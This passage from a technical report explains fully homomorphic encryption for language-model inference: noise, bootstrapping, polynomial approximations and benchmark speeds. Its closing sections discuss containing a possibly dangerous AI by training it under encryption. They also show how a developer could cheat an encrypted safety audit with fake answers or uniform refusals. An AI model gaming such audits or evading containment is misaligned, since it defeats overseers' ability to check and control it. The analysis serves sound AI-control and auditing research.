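These two operations are enough for a linear layer if the provider knows the weights. With weights of 5 and −3, the weighted sum of the two ciphertexts is (865, 34). This decrypts to 329, which the customer rounds to get 3, the correct value of 5 × 3 − 3 × 4. The provider only multiplied each half of each ciphertext by an ordinary number and added the results, which takes little computation. But the noise is now 5 × 4 − 3 × (−3) = 29. Once it reaches 50, the customer rounds to the wrong digit, so another layer with similar weights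 could ruin the result.

Attention also multiplies encrypted values by each other, which takes much more work. Multiplying the two decryption formulas, with *s* for the secret, gives

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The product has three parts instead of two, and the last needs *s*² to decrypt. The provider reduces the product to two parts by key switching, using an evaluation key that the customer supplies in advance. This key contains an encrypted form of *s*², which lets the provider merge the third part into the other two. In real schemes, key switching takes far more work than adding ciphertexts or multiplying them by known weights.

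Another problem is that each multiplication squares the scale (*Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, 2025). In the toy example, the two decrypted values are 304 and 397, and their product is 120,688, which represents 12 at a scale of 10,000 with noise of 688. Arithmetic modulo 1000 keeps only the 688 and loses the answer.

The customer therefore has to start with a larger modulus, such as 1,000,000, so that the product fits. The provider could then divide both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100, leaving about 1,207, which is 12 at the original scale with noise of about 7. The modulus would then be 10,000, too small for another product. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still go through. Multiplying by a fractional weight such as 0.52 also uses a level, because the provider has to scale the weight to a whole number first.

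A larger modulus allows more multiplications, but it also makes the noise smaller relative to the modulus, which makes the encryption easier to break. Keeping the encryption secure then requires a longer secret, which slows every operation.

### Bootstrapping

Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 with the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme. Decryption is itself a computation, so the provider can run it on encrypted data if the customer supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key. This step, called bootstrapping, produces a new ciphertext of the same message. The new ciphertext's noise depends on the bootstrapping step, not on earlier computation, so the provider can repeat the step as often as the network requires. The scheme only needs enough levels to evaluate its own decryption and at least one more operation. It also needs the extra security assumption that encrypting a key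 under itself doesn't reveal the key.

The toy example shows how this works in CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language models use. If the provider treats (123, 395) as a ciphertext modulo 1,000,000, the ciphertext decrypts to 395 − 2,091 = −1,696, which is 304 − 2 × 1,000. This still contains the message, but with an unwanted multiple of 1,000 added. The provider can't see the multiple, so it uses a polynomial that approximates taking the remainder to remove it. This takes many multiplications and adds a small error, but the ciphertext ends up with a larger modulus and more levels.

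A provider could avoid bootstrapping by sending intermediate ciphertexts back to the customer, who would decrypt and re-encrypt them. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) considers this option, which also lets the customer compute the non-linear functions exactly. But the customer has to stay online throughout and sees intermediate values that could help reveal the weights.

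### Many numbers in one ciphertext

CKKS replaces the toy's single numbers with polynomials, and each ciphertext is a pair of them. The polynomials commonly have 65,536 coefficients, which lets one ciphertext hold 32,768 separate numbers in positions called slots. An addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. CKKS also treats noise as ordinary rounding error, so in the toy example it would return 3.04 instead of rounding to 3.

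Ciphertexts are large because each coefficient is a number modulo the large starting modulus. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that runs a Meta model with 8 billion weights. At its settings, a fresh ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up nearly 40 megabytes, while the same numbers would fit in 64 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the modulus to 1,743 bits to reach 128-bit security with polynomials of the same size. The Themis modulus is about 2,200 bits long, so its security is probably below 128 bits.

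Addition works slot by slot, so to add two numbers in different slots of the same ciphertext, the provider first has to rotate the ciphertext, which shifts every number along by the same number of places. The shifted ciphertext would decrypt only under a shifted key, so each rotation requires a key switch. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), rotations account for more than half the computation in inference.

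Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup's diagonal method builds a matrix product out of rotations. Take the weight matrix [[2, 3], [5, 7]] and an encrypted input (1, 6). The matrix has two diagonals, (2, 7) and (3, 5), where the second wraps around the edge. The provider multiplies the first by the input, and the second by the input rotated one place:

(2, 7) × (1, 6) = (2, 42)

(3, 5) × (6, 1) = (18, 5)

Sum: (20, 47)

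This is the correct product, and it took one rotation. A matrix 4,096 numbers wide would take 4,095 rotations, which the baby-step giant-step method reduces to 126. The provider makes 63 copies of the input, rotated by 1 to 63 places, uses them to build 64 partial sums, and then rotates 63 of the sums by multiples of 64.

The provider must also convert the weights into polynomials before multiplying by them. *Efficient Homomorphic Matrix Computation for Secure Transformer Inference* (Kim, 2026) describes THOR, which stores matrices by their diagonals. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's layout to the 8-billion-weight model, each layer needed 425,984 of these polynomials, and preparing them took almost two-thirds of the time for the matrix products. Themis uses each polynomial for several ciphertexts, which removes most of this preparation.

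MOAI avoids rotations in linear layers by giving each feature its own ciphertext, which holds that feature's value for every token. A feature is one position in a token's list of numbers. Each output feature is then a weighted sum of whole ciphertexts, as in the toy example. But a text of 128 tokens fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so the provider needs 256 such texts at once to fill them all. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that this requires either one customer with many questions or several customers who share a key. Customers who share a key could decrypt each other's questions, so this layout best suits a single customer with a large set of documents.

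### Replacing non-linear functions with polynomials

CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate, so it can compute polynomials but not GELU, softmax or normalisation. The provider replaces each of these with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ well near zero. At x = −0.1 it gives 0.905, which is correct to three decimal places. At x = −10 it gives 41, but the true value is about 0.00005.

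A wider range or a smaller error requires a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels. A polynomial of degree 23 needs at least five levels, because each multiplication can at most double the degree. Zhang and colleagues use a degree-23 polynomial inside GELU, for inputs from −20 to 10, and the whole function takes seven levels.

Fan and colleagues chose the ranges by running the model on sample text, recording the largest and smallest inputs to each function, and widening the resulting ranges by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the range, and the polynomial's output might then be far off. The provider couldn't detect this, because it sees only ciphertexts. A few features in a language model tend to have much larger values than the rest, so the team also transformed the weights to spread these values over many features. This narrows the ranges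 the polynomials have to cover without changing the model's output.

Allowing larger errors also reduces computation. The model uses SiLU, a function similar to GELU, in every layer. When the team raised the permitted error from about 0.0002 to 0.02 for SiLU, and by smaller amounts elsewhere, the average degree of the SiLU polynomials fell from 64 to 23. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 12.67 with the exact functions and 12.79 with either set of polynomials. But the test covered only 1,016 tokens and ran the polynomials without encryption. The results table has only a placeholder for the encrypted model's perplexity.

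Softmax is harder because it involves an exponential, a sum and a division. One approximation of eˣ is (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶, which takes eight squarings. For division, the provider can start from a guess *y* for 1/*a* and repeatedly replace it with *y*(2 − *ay*). With *a* = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.2499994. Each round takes two multiplications, one after the other. Zhang and colleagues use a related method and found they needed at least ten rounds, which brings the whole softmax to about 20 levels.

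Ordinary software also subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers small. Finding the largest of many encrypted numbers requires a long series of comparisons, each of which is another polynomial. Themis instead subtracts a fixed estimate of the maximum from its calibration run. It then computes softmax on scores small enough for a low-degree polynomial, and scales them back up with the identity

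softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² ÷ Σ softmax(x)ⱼ²

If the softmax of two scores is 0.25 and 0.75, squaring these values gives 0.0625 and 0.5625. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.625, gives 0.1 and 0.9, the softmax of the doubled scores. Most layers of the 8-billion-weight model need two doublings, but the last layer needs five because its scores vary more. The extra doublings use up levels, so layers like this need extra bootstrapping.

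Normalisation requires an inverse square root. Themis approximates it with polynomials that have an average degree of over 200, far higher than SiLU's, but they take little time to evaluate because they act on only one number per token.

Encryption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for classifying text. Zhang and colleagues tested BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights, on three standard tasks. Encryption lowered its scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, for instance from 93.9 to 93.8 on judging whether film reviews are positive. The share of individual answers that changed was slightly larger, up to 1.4% on one task, because some changes corrected mistakes. Kim reports a 0.8% drop in accuracy for THOR on the same model.

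Developers can save more levels by replacing softmax or normalisation with a simpler function, but this usually requires retraining, and the provider is then no longer offering the original model. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) simplifies both functions, which cuts bootstrapping by up to 46%, and reports a loss of 0 to 1.5% of accuracy on a very small model. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys implementations of encrypted language models and reports that only 20% run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. It also reports that close approximations keep accuracy high for models with up to 8 billion weights, so retraining mainly saves computation.

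### One block from input to output

A transformer block is one layer of a language model, made up of attention followed by two large linear layers. BERT-base has twelve blocks. The customer splits the text into tokens, looks up each token's list of 768 numbers, and encrypts the lists. The table shows how one block in MOAI processes the encrypted lists. The rotation counts are averages per text in a batch of 256 and exclude those inside bootstrapping.

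| Step | Levels before and after | Rotations | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the query, key and value weights | 15 → 14 | 0 | None |
| Multiply queries by keys | 14 → 13 | 384 | None |
| Softmax | 13 → 3 | 0 | Row sums only |
| Multiply the softmax output by the values | 3 → 2 | 420 | None |
| Multiply by the attention output weights | 2 → 1 | 0 | All 768 features afterwards |
| Normalisation | 21 → 1 | 0 | All 768 features afterwards |
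| Linear layer, 768 to 3,072 features | 10 → 9 | 0 | None |
| GELU | 9 → 2 | 0 | None |
| Linear layer, 3,072 to 768 features | 2 → 1 | 0 | All 768 features afterwards |
| Normalisation | 21 → 1 | 0 | All 768 features afterwards |

All the rotations are in attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and compares each token's query with every token's key. In MOAI's layout, different tokens occupy different slots, so comparing a token with the one five places later requires rotating the keys by five tokens. The scores for each distance go into a separate ciphertext. A token's scores are then in the same slot of 128 different ciphertexts, so the provider can compute their sum for softmax without rotations.

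The provider does every full bootstrap where the data has 768 features rather than 3,072, so each one renews a quarter as many ciphertexts. In softmax, the provider saves even more by bootstrapping only the sums, just before the division, because each attention head has one ciphertext of sums and 128 of scores.

Bootstrapping raises a ciphertext to level 21, but the provider lowers it to 10 or 15 before the large matrix products, which run faster with a smaller modulus. After the last block, the provider computes the encrypted classification scores and sends them to the customer, who decrypts them.

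The four full bootstraps take about three-quarters of MOAI's GPU time. In the middle layer that Fan and colleagues timed in Themis, bootstrapping took about a fifth of the time and matrix products took roughly half. Model size probably explains part of the difference, because doubling the number of features doubles the number of values to bootstrap but quadruples the number of weights in a typical linear layer.

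### TFHE

TFHE can compute a non-linear function during bootstrapping. Like the toy scheme, it encrypts one number at a time. The provider writes a table of the function's outputs as the coefficients of a polynomial. Bootstrapping then shifts the coefficients by the encrypted number, without revealing it, and extracts the one that ends up first. If the table is 0, 1, 4, 9 and the encrypted number is 2, the shift brings 4 to the front, and the provider gets an encryption of 4 with fresh noise. Computing a different function only requires a different table.

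*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this method. A typical table has 2,048 entries, so it can distinguish inputs to only about 11 bits. This is too coarse for the division in softmax, where the sums vary widely. Using a single table there can more than double a model's perplexity. TFHE is also slow on long lists because it handles each number separately.

In softmax, the exponential applies to every score, but the division needs only one reciprocal for the whole list. ROSETTA therefore computes the exponentials in CKKS and converts only their sum to TFHE. It divides the lookup table into segments, with more entries where the function changes quickly, which raises precision to 12 to 19 bits. In one example with 1,024 scores, using both schemes took 22 seconds, compared with 44 in CKKS alone and 58 in TFHE alone. The advantage is greatest when a model generates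 text one token at a time, because many of the non-linear steps then involve too few numbers to fill a CKKS ciphertext.

### Multiplying encrypted matrices directly

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Yongwoo Lee, 2025) presents a scheme, known as GL, that multiplies encrypted matrices without rotations. In GL, the two halves of a ciphertext behave like matrices. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives the same four products as in the toy example, b₁b₂, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₁a₂, but each is now an ordinary matrix product of unencrypted numbers, which computers calculate very efficiently. One key switch, which takes up to four times as much computation as usual, completes the operation.

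Earlier methods could also turn encrypted matrix products into ordinary ones, but they stored the data in the polynomials' coefficients. Non-linear functions work on slots, so the provider had to convert the data before each one. GL keeps everything in slots. In a test Gentry and Lee (2026) presented in a talk on the scheme, an encrypted multiplication took 11.6 seconds, including 7.4 for the ordinary matrix products and 3.3 for key switching.

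GL also speeds up part of bootstrapping. In CKKS, two steps move the data from coefficients to slots and back, and both are multiplications by fixed matrices. *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Crockett, Gentry and colleagues, 2026) computes them with GL's matrix product. This reduced the two steps' share of the bootstrapping time to 20%, from 55–72% in earlier CKKS versions. Most of the other time goes to the polynomial that computes the remainder, which GL does not simplify.

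Whether bootstrapping gets faster overall depends on the implementation. *Low-Depth Bootstrapping for Matrix-Native FHE* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) compared CKKS and GL on equal-sized pieces of data. CKKS took between 0.78 and 1.21 times as long as GL on one processor thread, and between 1.05 and 1.95 times as long on 32 threads.

GL's main drawback is its memory use, because a single ciphertext holds a whole batch of matrices. Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) estimate in *Terrazzo* that a direct GPU implementation would need terabytes of memory even for small language models. Their system fits BERT-base on a 32-gigabyte consumer GPU by working on one slice of a ciphertext at a time. Like MOAI, it reaches its best speed with 256 inputs at once, so GL doesn't yet remove the need for large batches.

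### Who holds the key and who knows the weights

In all these systems, the customer creates the secret key and never shares it. The provider gets the encrypted question and the evaluation keys, which let it multiply, rotate and bootstrap ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The provider learns the length of the text and can see the weights, since it uses them unencrypted. The customer usually knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

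Encryption alone doesn't fully protect the weights from the customer. In the toy, the weighted sum decrypted to 3 with noise of 29. The customer knows the original messages, 3 and 4, and the original noise, 4 and −3. If the weights are small, they must satisfy

3w₁ + 4w₂ = 3

4w₁ − 3w₂ = 29

The only solution is 5 and −3, the secret weights. A deep network with bootstrapping mixes the noise far more thoroughly, but that doesn't guarantee the weights stay hidden. To hide them, the provider can add an encryption of zero with much larger noise to the result before returning it, which uses up some precision. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights confidential, while Fan and colleagues treat them as public, which is reasonable for an open model but wouldn't suit a company that keeps its model secret.

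To generate each token of a reply, the customer can decrypt the scores for the possible next tokens, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. The customer must stay involved throughout and sees the model's full scores, which reveal more about the model than the chosen token alone. The provider could instead choose the token under encryption, but it would have to look up the new token's list of numbers without knowing which token it is, and keep an encrypted record of the earlier keys and values. Researchers have built versions of several of these parts, but Lim and colleagues still describe combining them into one system as an open problem.

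## How slow is encrypted inference today?

The fastest published system takes about a minute and a half on one H100 to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, with a model of 8 billion weights. Without encryption, the same GPU takes about 0.03 seconds. Encryption therefore increases GPU time by a factor of about 3,000, or more than 20,000 compared with a busy, well-tuned server processing unencrypted prompts. Writing a reply is slower still, at about half a minute per token on eight GPUs.

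### The fastest systems

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) describes a compiler that divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. The system ran Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model, on 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Its encrypted algorithm comes from an earlier system, Sylph, whose developers reported 116 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and 20 seconds on eight. TurboFHE took 85.3 and 21.6 seconds on the same hardware.

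*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version of Sylph in January. Sylph ran Llama-2-7B on prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128, which would suit a customer with a private question about a public document. On eight RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards, it took 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each token of the reply. The prompt time works out to 0.66 seconds per encrypted token. Dividing by all 4,096 tokens gives only 0.02 seconds, because it counts the 3,968 tokens that the provider reads unencrypted. Park and colleagues calculated their times by timing one of the model's 32 blocks and multiplying by 32, and they left out the step that chooses the next token.

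Part of the speed comes from avoiding extreme values. In Llama models, a few special tokens near the start of a text produce very large numbers inside the network, and the polynomials that replace non-linear functions would have to cover that range. Park and colleagues put fixed tokens of this kind in front of every prompt. These contain nothing private, so the provider can process them once without encryption. This reduced the largest input to normalisation for the remaining tokens from 2,244 to 7.65, which allows polynomials of lower degree.

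*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 62 seconds for 128 tokens of Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's public code on eight H100s, one block took 1.87 seconds. That is about 60 seconds for all 32 blocks, close to the published time.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Time for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 94.5 s |
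| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Sylph | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s |
| Sylph, January version | Llama-2-7B | 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 370 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight H100s | 62 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 366 s |

Using more GPUs shortens the wait but raises the cost, because total GPU time goes up. TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, which adds up to 202 seconds of GPU time. The total rises because many steps have to wait for earlier ones and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. A provider with eight customers waiting would finish all their requests sooner by giving each customer one GPU.

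### Slowdown against plain inference

Jayashankar and colleagues also give times without encryption. One H100 runs Llama-3-8B on the plain prompt in 0.03 seconds, so on a single GPU:

Cerium: 370 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 12,000

TurboFHE: 94.5 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3,200

The plain inference time is rounded. If the true value is between 0.025 and 0.035 seconds, TurboFHE's slowdown is between 2,700 and 3,800 times. Dividing the 25.3 seconds for encrypted inference on eight GPUs by the 0.03 seconds for plain inference on one GPU would give a slowdown of only about 840 times, but the encrypted run would use 6,700 times as much GPU time.

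A plain time of 0.03 seconds is also slow for an H100. The chip can fetch the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory in about 0.005 seconds, and a busy server shares even that among many prompts. Operation counts give an estimate for such a server, assuming again that an H100 runs at half its 16-bit peak:

Multiplications: 8 billion × 128 = 1.02 trillion

Plain run: 1.02 trillion ÷ 247 trillion per second = 0.0041 seconds

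Slowdown of TurboFHE: 94.5 ÷ 0.0041 ≈ 23,000

Under the same assumption, FlashProve's slowdown was about 130 times, so hiding a prompt from the provider currently takes around 175 times as much GPU time as proving the provider's computation. At $3 an hour for an H100, TurboFHE would cost about $615 per million prompt tokens. Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than plain inference, which lies between the two estimates for TurboFHE.

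### Why a large speed-up can leave a large slowdown

Papers on FHE usually report speed-ups over earlier FHE systems, so a customer can't use these figures to compare a system with ordinary inference. De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) report in *EncryptedLLM* that their encrypted forward pass of GPT-2 runs over 200 times faster than the encrypted computation on an ordinary processor, so the speed-up is mainly a measure of how much a GPU helps. Guzelhan and colleagues report that ELLMo is 1.4 times as fast as the best earlier encrypted systems on BERT-Tiny, a model far smaller than BERT-base.

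The difference is clearest for BERT-base, because several teams have run it on the same type of GPU. The last column shows each time divided by the 0.009 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues report for an unencrypted run on an A100.

| System | Time per input on one A100 | Speed-up over THOR | Slowdown against a single plain run |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | 602 s | 1 | 67,000 |
| Cerium | 66 s | 9 | 7,300 |
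| Terrazzo, 256 inputs at once | 30 s | 20 | 3,300 |
| TurboFHE | 24.6 s | 24.5 | 2,700 |

Shokri and Tsoutsos report that Terrazzo is 2.2 to 20 times faster than earlier systems on one A100. The low end of that range matches a comparison with Cerium's time, and the high end matches a comparison with THOR's. But Terrazzo's 30 seconds is an average over a batch, and the whole batch takes more than two hours. On an RTX 5090, a newer consumer card, the average falls to 7 seconds and the batch takes half an hour.

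Terrazzo processes 256 inputs together, so a fair unencrypted baseline would too. BERT-base has 110 million weights, so a 128-token input needs about 14 billion multiplications, which an A100 at half its peak speed would finish in about 0.0002 seconds. Terrazzo and TurboFHE are both well over 100,000 times slower than that. By the same calculation, TurboFHE's slowdown for Llama-3-8B is about 12,000 times on an A100. Encryption therefore seems to slow small models more than large ones, although the two TurboFHE tests also used different encrypted algorithms.

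Some comparisons involve even more differences at once. *CipherGenome* (2026) runs a DNA sequence model on a server that spends 8.1 microseconds per token on one expert, while a CKKS program takes at least 49 seconds. The ratio is about six million, but it compares an H100 processing 4,096 tokens with a processor handling one token. CipherGenome also leaves the non-linear functions to the customer, who exchanges data with the server twice per layer. A full run on 1,024 tokens takes 6.85 seconds on two H100s. It also transfers about 9 gigabytes, which would take over a minute on a one-gigabit connection.

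The 20 systems that Al Badawi and colleagues surveyed use different metrics, so the researchers propose a standard card for developers to report each system's configuration and results. They also released their own reference system, POLARIS, which so far runs only two very small versions of BERT.

### Where the time and memory go

Bootstrapping takes a smaller share of inference time in larger models. Cerium performs 997 bootstraps for BERT-base and 5,890 for Llama-3-8B. One bootstrap takes 19.5 milliseconds on an H100. If they all run at that speed, bootstrapping takes about 54% of inference time for BERT-base and 31% for Llama-3-8B.

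The change is sharper for MOAI, where bootstrapping took about three-quarters of the time on BERT-base. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on one layer of Llama-3-8B, the three bootstraps outside attention took 14% of the listed time, while multiplying by the weight matrices after attention took 76%. Faster bootstrapping would therefore speed up MOAI much less on a language model than its BERT results suggest.

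In TurboFHE, the large matrix products in attention and the chains of bootstraps in softmax and normalisation limit the speed on several GPUs. The bootstraps in a chain have to run one after another, and splitting a single bootstrap among eight H100s makes it only 1.6 times faster.

Memory is the other obstacle. Llama-3-8B's weights take up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but 112 terabytes once Cerium's compiler has turned them into polynomials for multiplication. Much of this is repetition, because the layout copies the same weights many times within each polynomial to save rotations. If the copies repeat at regular intervals, the polynomial consists of runs of equal numbers, and Cerium stores one number per run. This reduces the total to 982 gigabytes without changing the result.

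That is still about twelve times the memory of an H100, so Cerium keeps the polynomials in the host computer and copies each layer's share to the GPU shortly before it is needed. On one B200, planning these transfers in advance cut the time from 3,334 to 275 seconds. Themis instead prepares the polynomials during the run, which takes computation but let Fan and colleagues fit the whole run into about 63 gigabytes of GPU memory.

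The evaluation keys typically add 10 to 50 gigabytes. A customer would have to upload them before the first request, which would take about 13 to 67 minutes at 100 megabits a second. Each customer has different keys, so a provider also has to swap the keys in GPU memory when it switches between customers.

### Writing a reply

The January version of Sylph takes 0.66 seconds per encrypted prompt token and 33 seconds per reply token. Reply tokens take fifty times as long because a prompt fills a ciphertext's slots with many tokens at once, while a reply has only one new token at a time. A bootstrap takes the same time whether the ciphertext is nearly empty or full. A server running unencrypted inference would use the spare capacity for other customers' requests, but ciphertexts under different keys can't share a bootstrap.

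A reply of 100 tokens would take 55 minutes, plus the time to choose each token. If the provider chooses tokens under encryption, it has to find the highest score in the whole vocabulary, which took 2.5 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' test.

For a single user, the speed of plain generation depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Llama-2-7B has about 14 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits, and the stored keys and values for 4,096 tokens add about 2 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 reads 1.01 terabytes a second:

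Plain token: 16 ÷ 1,010 = 0.016 seconds on one GPU

Encrypted token: 33 × 8 = 264 seconds of GPU time

Slowdown: 264 ÷ 0.016 ≈ 17,000

With four GPUs instead of eight, an encrypted token takes only slightly longer, about 38 seconds, and the slowdown in GPU time falls to a factor of about 9,500. Both slowdowns would be larger compared with an unencrypted server that generates replies for many users at once.

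### What encrypted inference is good for now

Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that FHE can now run large models in principle but remains impractical for many uses where someone is waiting for the answer. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest uses where secrecy matters more than speed. For example, a hospital could have an outside company assess a patient's genetic risk, or a law firm could search a client's documents for evidence.

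A delay of a minute or two is acceptable for one patient, but in legal searches over many documents, total GPU time matters more than the delay. With TurboFHE, running Llama-3-8B on a million passages of 128 tokens would take three years on one H100, or about $79,000 at $3 an hour. BERT-base takes 15 seconds per passage on the same GPU, so the same number of passages would cost about $12,500. A small classifier is therefore much more realistic than a language model for bulk work.

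A customer who wants to keep a question private from the provider of an open model can run the model on their own hardware. Jayashankar and colleagues list a time of 1.5 seconds for Llama-3-8B to read the unencrypted prompt on a CPU alone. An encrypted service with eight H100s takes at least fifteen times as long. Encryption makes more sense when the provider keeps the weights secret, or when the model is too large for the customer's hardware. But the largest models in Al Badawi and colleagues' survey have 8 billion weights, and the secret models that companies sell are generally much larger.

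Jayashankar and colleagues say encrypted inference also still needs efficient storage of encrypted keys and values, polynomials that stay accurate on unusual or hostile inputs, lower energy use, and a way to serve many encrypted requests together without running out of memory. They checked their encrypted Llama-3-8B only on multiple-choice questions, because standard language-model tests need longer prompts.

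### Could anyone train a model under encryption?

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed using FHE to contain an AI system that might be dangerous. Its developers would train and test it under encryption and decrypt it only if it passed its safety tests. Sceptics object that FHE slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and that the slowdown is structural, so better hardware can't remove it.

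The measured slowdowns for inference fall within that range. But the sceptical case also relies on a formula in which the amount of computation grows as 2ᴸ, where *L* is the number of multiplications that must happen in sequence. By that formula, the roughly 20 levels of one softmax in MOAI would multiply the computation by about a million, and the next softmax would do so again. The slowdown would then grow without limit as networks got deeper, so no fixed range could be right.

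Bootstrapping prevents this by renewing ciphertexts, so a late block of the network takes about as long as an early one. Running time is then roughly proportional to the number of operations. Cerium's times fit this well. You et al. measured 10.6 seconds for one block on one H100. At that rate, 32 blocks would take about 340 seconds, and the published time for the whole model is 370 seconds.

TurboFHE processes a 128-token prompt, which requires 1.02 trillion multiplications, in 94.5 seconds, or less than a tenth of a nanosecond per multiplication. Another premise is that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds for plain ones. That would be about a billion times slower, far outside the claimed range, and the same prompt would take about 290,000 years if the multiplications were done one after another. The nine-second figure is probably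 for exact arithmetic on one pair of encrypted integers. CKKS works on thousands of approximate numbers at a time, and most multiplications during inference involve an unencrypted weight.

The claim about hardware, that encryption increases the amount of data and the number of operations by 100 to 1,000 times on any chip, is partly right. Fresh ciphertexts in Themis are about 600 times as large as the numbers they encrypt, which supports the part about data. But some of the slowdown comes from the chip. An H100 can do about 30 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 32-bit integer operations, which FHE relies on. This helps explain why TurboFHE runs faster on an RTX PRO 6000, which has more integer capacity than an H100 but less than half the memory bandwidth.

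The most optimistic forecast from sceptics is that new chips and algorithms might eventually reduce the slowdown to 10 to 100 times. If encryption requires at least 100 times as many operations, chips alone are unlikely to achieve that. But algorithms and software have improved quickly. TurboFHE runs BERT-base 24.5 times faster than was reported for THOR a year earlier on the same type of GPU, so today's slowdown is a poor guide to how small it could become.

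For training, the sceptical conclusion survives without the faulty premises. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as many multiplications per token as reading a prompt. At TurboFHE's speed:

Reading: 94.5 ÷ 128 = 0.74 seconds per token

Training: 3 × 0.74 × 15 trillion = 33 trillion seconds, or about a million years on one H100

Even this is optimistic, because after the first update the weights would depend on encrypted data, so they would have to be encrypted too. Every linear layer would then multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers, which takes far more computation. At Themis's settings, 8 billion encrypted weights would take up almost 10 terabytes. The polynomials for non-linear functions would also be hard to design, because nobody could see how the range of values changed during training.

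Cost is also a valid objection to encrypted training. If a plain training run costs $100 million, a 3,000-fold slowdown would raise that to $300 billion. Even a tenfold slowdown would add $900 million, which few companies would spend voluntarily.

Existing tools for training on private data avoid most of this work. In Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8*, a software library for fine-tuning language models on encrypted data, the server computes only the linear layers under encryption, and the customer's computer adjusts the fine-tuning weights. This protects the customer's data, but it wouldn't contain a dangerous model, because the customer holds the newly trained weights unencrypted.

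Encrypting only the safety tests would take much less computation. At 33 seconds per token, one server with eight RTX 4090s would take about a year to generate a million tokens of replies, and longer if the weights were encrypted too. A government could afford that for a model of this size. But the developers would have trained the model without encryption, so a readable copy would exist before the first test.

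## Can a computation on encrypted data also be verified?

A computation on encrypted data can also be verified, but so far only on a small scale. Researchers have proved the correctness of single encrypted matrix products of roughly the size found in a language model. One team has carried out part of the proof for encrypted runs of small neural networks and estimated the time for the rest. Nobody has yet proved an encrypted run of a whole language model.

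Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a company's model helps with dangerous requests. The auditor keeps the test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train the next model to pass. The developer keeps the weights secret. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor reveals the test texts after the developer commits to the weights, so they stay secret for only one test. With FHE, the auditor could encrypt the questions and reuse them.

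But the auditor would have no evidence of what the developer computed. In the toy scheme from earlier, with the secret key 17, an honest developer multiplies encryptions of 3 and 4 by the weights 5 and −3 and returns (865, 34), which decrypts to 3. A developer who uses the weights 1 and 1 returns (373, 42), which decrypts to 7. Both results are valid ciphertexts. The developer can also ignore the questions and return (0, 500), which decrypts to 5 under any key. Similarly, a developer could answer every dangerous request with an encrypted refusal.

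Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) point out in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* that cheating can also expose the key. Suppose the developer returns (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the auditor publishes the decrypted answers. These pairs decrypt to 983, 966 and 949, which round to the digits 0, 0 and 9. Only keys from 17 to 25 give those three digits, so the developer has narrowed 1,000 possible keys to nine. With the key, the developer could read all the questions.

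| Party | Must hide | Must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The test questions and the key | The committed weights produced these answers from these questions |
| Developer | The weights | The auditor sends real questions, not ciphertexts designed to extract the weights, and reports the score honestly |

### Hiding the weights from the key holder

FHE protects the party that holds the key. It does not by itself protect the other party's private computation (Hwang, 2025, *Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation*). In the toy scheme, the key holder could work out both weights from the noise left in the result.

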